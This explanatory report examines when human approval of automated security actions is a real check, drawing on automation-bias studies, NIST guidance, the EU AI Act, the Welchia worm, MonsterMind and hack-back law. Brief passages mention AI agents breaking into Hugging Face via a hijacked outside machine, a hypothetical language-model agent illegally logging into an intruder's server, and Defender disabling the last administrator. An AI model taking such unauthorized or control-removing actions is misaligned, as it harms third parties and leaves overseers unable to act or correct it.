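In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improved, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Reliability may be the larger obstacle, since a clear explanation helps an analyst find the software's mistakes without making them less likely. Among Bromiley's respondents, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025.

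### When approval is a real check

Human approval prevents mistakes only if the analyst has time to look for them. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that an organization with 4,500 alarms a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alarm ten minutes. A team of ten could give each one about a minute. Proposed actions are fewer than alarms, but the same people have to review both. Crowley notes that organizations often hand off-hours monitoring to an outside company, so the people reviewing actions at night may not know which server a hospital's wards depend on.

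Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a mostly reliable computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The people with the computer missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments they knew were accurate. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found the same errors among experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, as they do in a busy SOC.

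Most of that research concerns cockpits and control rooms. The best evidence from security is a randomized trial that Microsoft ran with 167 analysts. Those with an AI agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate, according to Badlani and Bansal. These results show that good advice helps, but they leave open what analysts do with bad advice. The value of approval depends on that, and an average over all cases can hide it.

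About two thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The survey doesn't show whether the teams noticed these mistakes before or after acting on them. Respondents also had more confidence in AI's unreviewed decisions about incident response (37%) than in its ability to confirm that a threat is real (30%). This is strange, because a good response depends on correctly judging whether there is a threat.

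The action threshold can be extended to show when approval is worth the wait. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is correct, g the share of wrong actions that the analyst stops, and d the share of the averted damage that occurs while the software waits. C is again the cost of a wrong action and D the damage that a correct one averts. If we ignore the analyst's wages and any correct actions the analyst mistakenly rejects, approval is better than acting at once when:

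(1 − p) × g × C > p × d × D

Suppose half the proposed actions are correct and the analyst stops half the wrong ones. For the office laptop (C = $200, D = $20,000), approval is worthwhile only if waiting loses less than 0.5% of the benefit. For the hospital server (C = $250,000, D = $750,000), the limit is about 17%, so a short delay is often acceptable. But if a rushed analyst stops only one wrong action in ten, the server's limit falls to about 3%, and approval mostly adds delay.

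A team can measure g, the share of wrong proposals its analysts reject, by occasionally inserting one it knows is wrong and counting how many analysts approve it. It can raise g by sending analysts fewer requests and showing them the evidence before the recommendation. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026), Bromiley advises analysts to check a tool's output in proportion to the harm a mistake would do. By that rule, a team would let software isolate laptops without approval and have its analysts focus on servers.

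### What NIST's incident guidance says

In April 2025 NIST replaced its 2012 guide to handling security incidents with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guide suggests that organizations consider configuring their technology to carry out some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network for repair, or halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). It also suggests authorizing internet and cloud providers to act automatically on the organization's behalf, for instance against large DDoS attacks.

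The guide lists both suggestions as considerations. Its other category, recommendations, covers what an organization should do, according to Tandem, a vendor of compliance software. For containment, the guide recommends that incident handlers be able to choose and perform actions by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automated ones. An organization that follows the guide may therefore let software act without approval, but its staff should still be able to act themselves. On Enriquez's test network, Defender disabled the last administrator, so nobody inside could have done so.

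NIST uses the same wording for eradication, which includes deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. Deletion is harder to undo, so a stricter standard would have made sense for it. The guide also sets no minimum precision and no cap on the number of actions. It advises organizations to tune their monitoring until false positives are at "acceptable levels" and leaves them to decide what is acceptable.

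NIST usefully suggests that organizations decide in advance how long a containment measure should last: hours for an emergency workaround, two weeks for a temporary one, or permanently. This advice is for people who select actions by hand, but it would suit software at least as well, because an automated block meant to be temporary won't expire unless someone has set a timer.

### Why the EU AI Act largely leaves security software out

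The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Security software would therefore probably fall outside this category, even if it could disconnect a waterworks' controllers. The recital's examples of safety components are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers and systems that monitor water pressure.

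A vendor of automated response can therefore usually argue that the oversight duties don't apply to its product. Many simple products are exempt anyway, because the Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

The exclusion appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. The Act defines safety components to include those whose malfunction endangers people's health or safety, and a learned filter could do that by wrongly dropping an operator's command to open a relief valve. The exclusion also covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity, so a product that watched for both intruders and dangerous pressure would not qualify. Selling the same behavioral profiles to employers for evaluating staff could also make a vendor's product high-risk, because the Act lists that use separately.

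Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require that people can understand such a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. It generally won't require them to approve each action, so a high-risk security product could still isolate a computer at once, provided that a competent person could notice and reverse the action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, for which the article will normally require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

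### The worm that repaired other people's computers

An organization can accept the risk of automated response on its own network, but not on someone else's. In August 2003, someone imposed that risk on a very large number of other people's computers by releasing a worm called Welchia, or Nachi. The Blaster worm had begun spreading on 11 August through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later, Welchia began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and looked for more machines to repair.

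Welchia's author, who remains unknown, had apparently thought about some of the risks. The worm could enter a computer this way only if the computer had the flaw, and the repair was the one Microsoft recommended. The worm also removed itself when the computer's clock reached 2004.

Welchia still caused outages, mostly through its search for new machines. Before trying to enter a computer, the worm sent a ping, a short message to check whether a machine was there. Infected computers pinged so many addresses that they congested their own networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it interrupted the State Department system that checks visa applicants' names against a watch list.

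The author could not have fixed the worm after releasing it, because a worm has no central control that can recall it. The author also could not check, as an administrator applying a patch can, which computers would fail with the patch or which were doing work that a restart would ruin.

In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete web shells, small programs that gave intruders remote control, from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States. The FBI removed the shells it had identified but did not patch the servers or search them for other malware. Many owners learned of the operation only afterward.

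### MonsterMind and the US ban on striking back

Striking back is meant to disable a computer that seems to be attacking, unlike repairing a stranger's computer, which is meant to help its owner. The only well-known claim that a government planned to automate such strikes comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

In August 2014 Snowden told James Bamford, writing for *Wired*, about an NSA program called MonsterMind. He said the software would look for patterns of foreign attack in internet traffic and block attacks automatically, and that it could also counterattack with no person involved. He objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then counterattack a Russian hospital. He also argued that finding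 the attacks would require analyzing virtually all traffic entering the country.

The NSA did not confirm Snowden's account of MonsterMind, and no public document is known to show that the agency finished or used the program. Only his statement supports the claim that it would retaliate automatically. Automatic blocking is much easier to believe, since commercial products already did it. His objection is sound whether or not MonsterMind existed, because a forged address could lead a system that retaliates to damage the wrong machine, not just block it.

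Private companies in the United States may not strike back at an attacker's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and it makes no exception for someone whom that computer is attacking. The ban doesn't cover ordinary automated responses, such as dropping a packet or disabling one's own user account, because they don't access anyone else's machine. A language-model agent might violate the ban more easily. If it found the password for an intruder's server in a piece of malware and logged in to see what the intruder had stolen, the login would probably be illegal, even though an investigator might consider it the obvious next step.

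Representative Tom Graves tried to loosen the ban with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given companies a defense against criminal charges if they left their own networks to identify an attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behavior. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and they would not have been allowed to destroy other people's data. Neither version reached a vote. A 2021 bill by Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse would have required only a study of the idea, and it also did not become law.

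Supporters of letting victims strike back argue that the police cannot pursue most intrusions. The main difficulty is that an attacking computer often belongs to another victim. Two days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took over an outside machine to use as a base. If Hugging Face had disabled that machine, it would have harmed the owner, and the agents could have moved to another machine.

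### Who must approve under Japan's law

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a pair of laws on active cyber defense, which the government planned to have fully in force by 2027. They let the police, and in some cases the armed forces, enter a server being used for a serious attack and neutralize it, for example by removing the attack program. To help find such servers, the laws also let the government collect technical data, such as addresses and commands, from communications that cross Japan's borders.

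Officials normally need prior approval from a new independent oversight commission, and they must consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The police act first in most cases, but the prime minister can order the armed forces to join when a sophisticated foreign attack threatens especially important systems. Specially appointed officers carry out the operation, so it is not automated response, despite the word "active".

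In an emergency, officials may act without the commission's prior approval and notify it afterward. The exception is reasonable because an attack on a power grid may require a response before the commission can meet. But serious attacks are often urgent, and if officials used the exception routinely, the commission would mostly review finished operations. It could still condemn a mistake, such as disabling the wrong server, and recommend changes, but it could not prevent that mistake.
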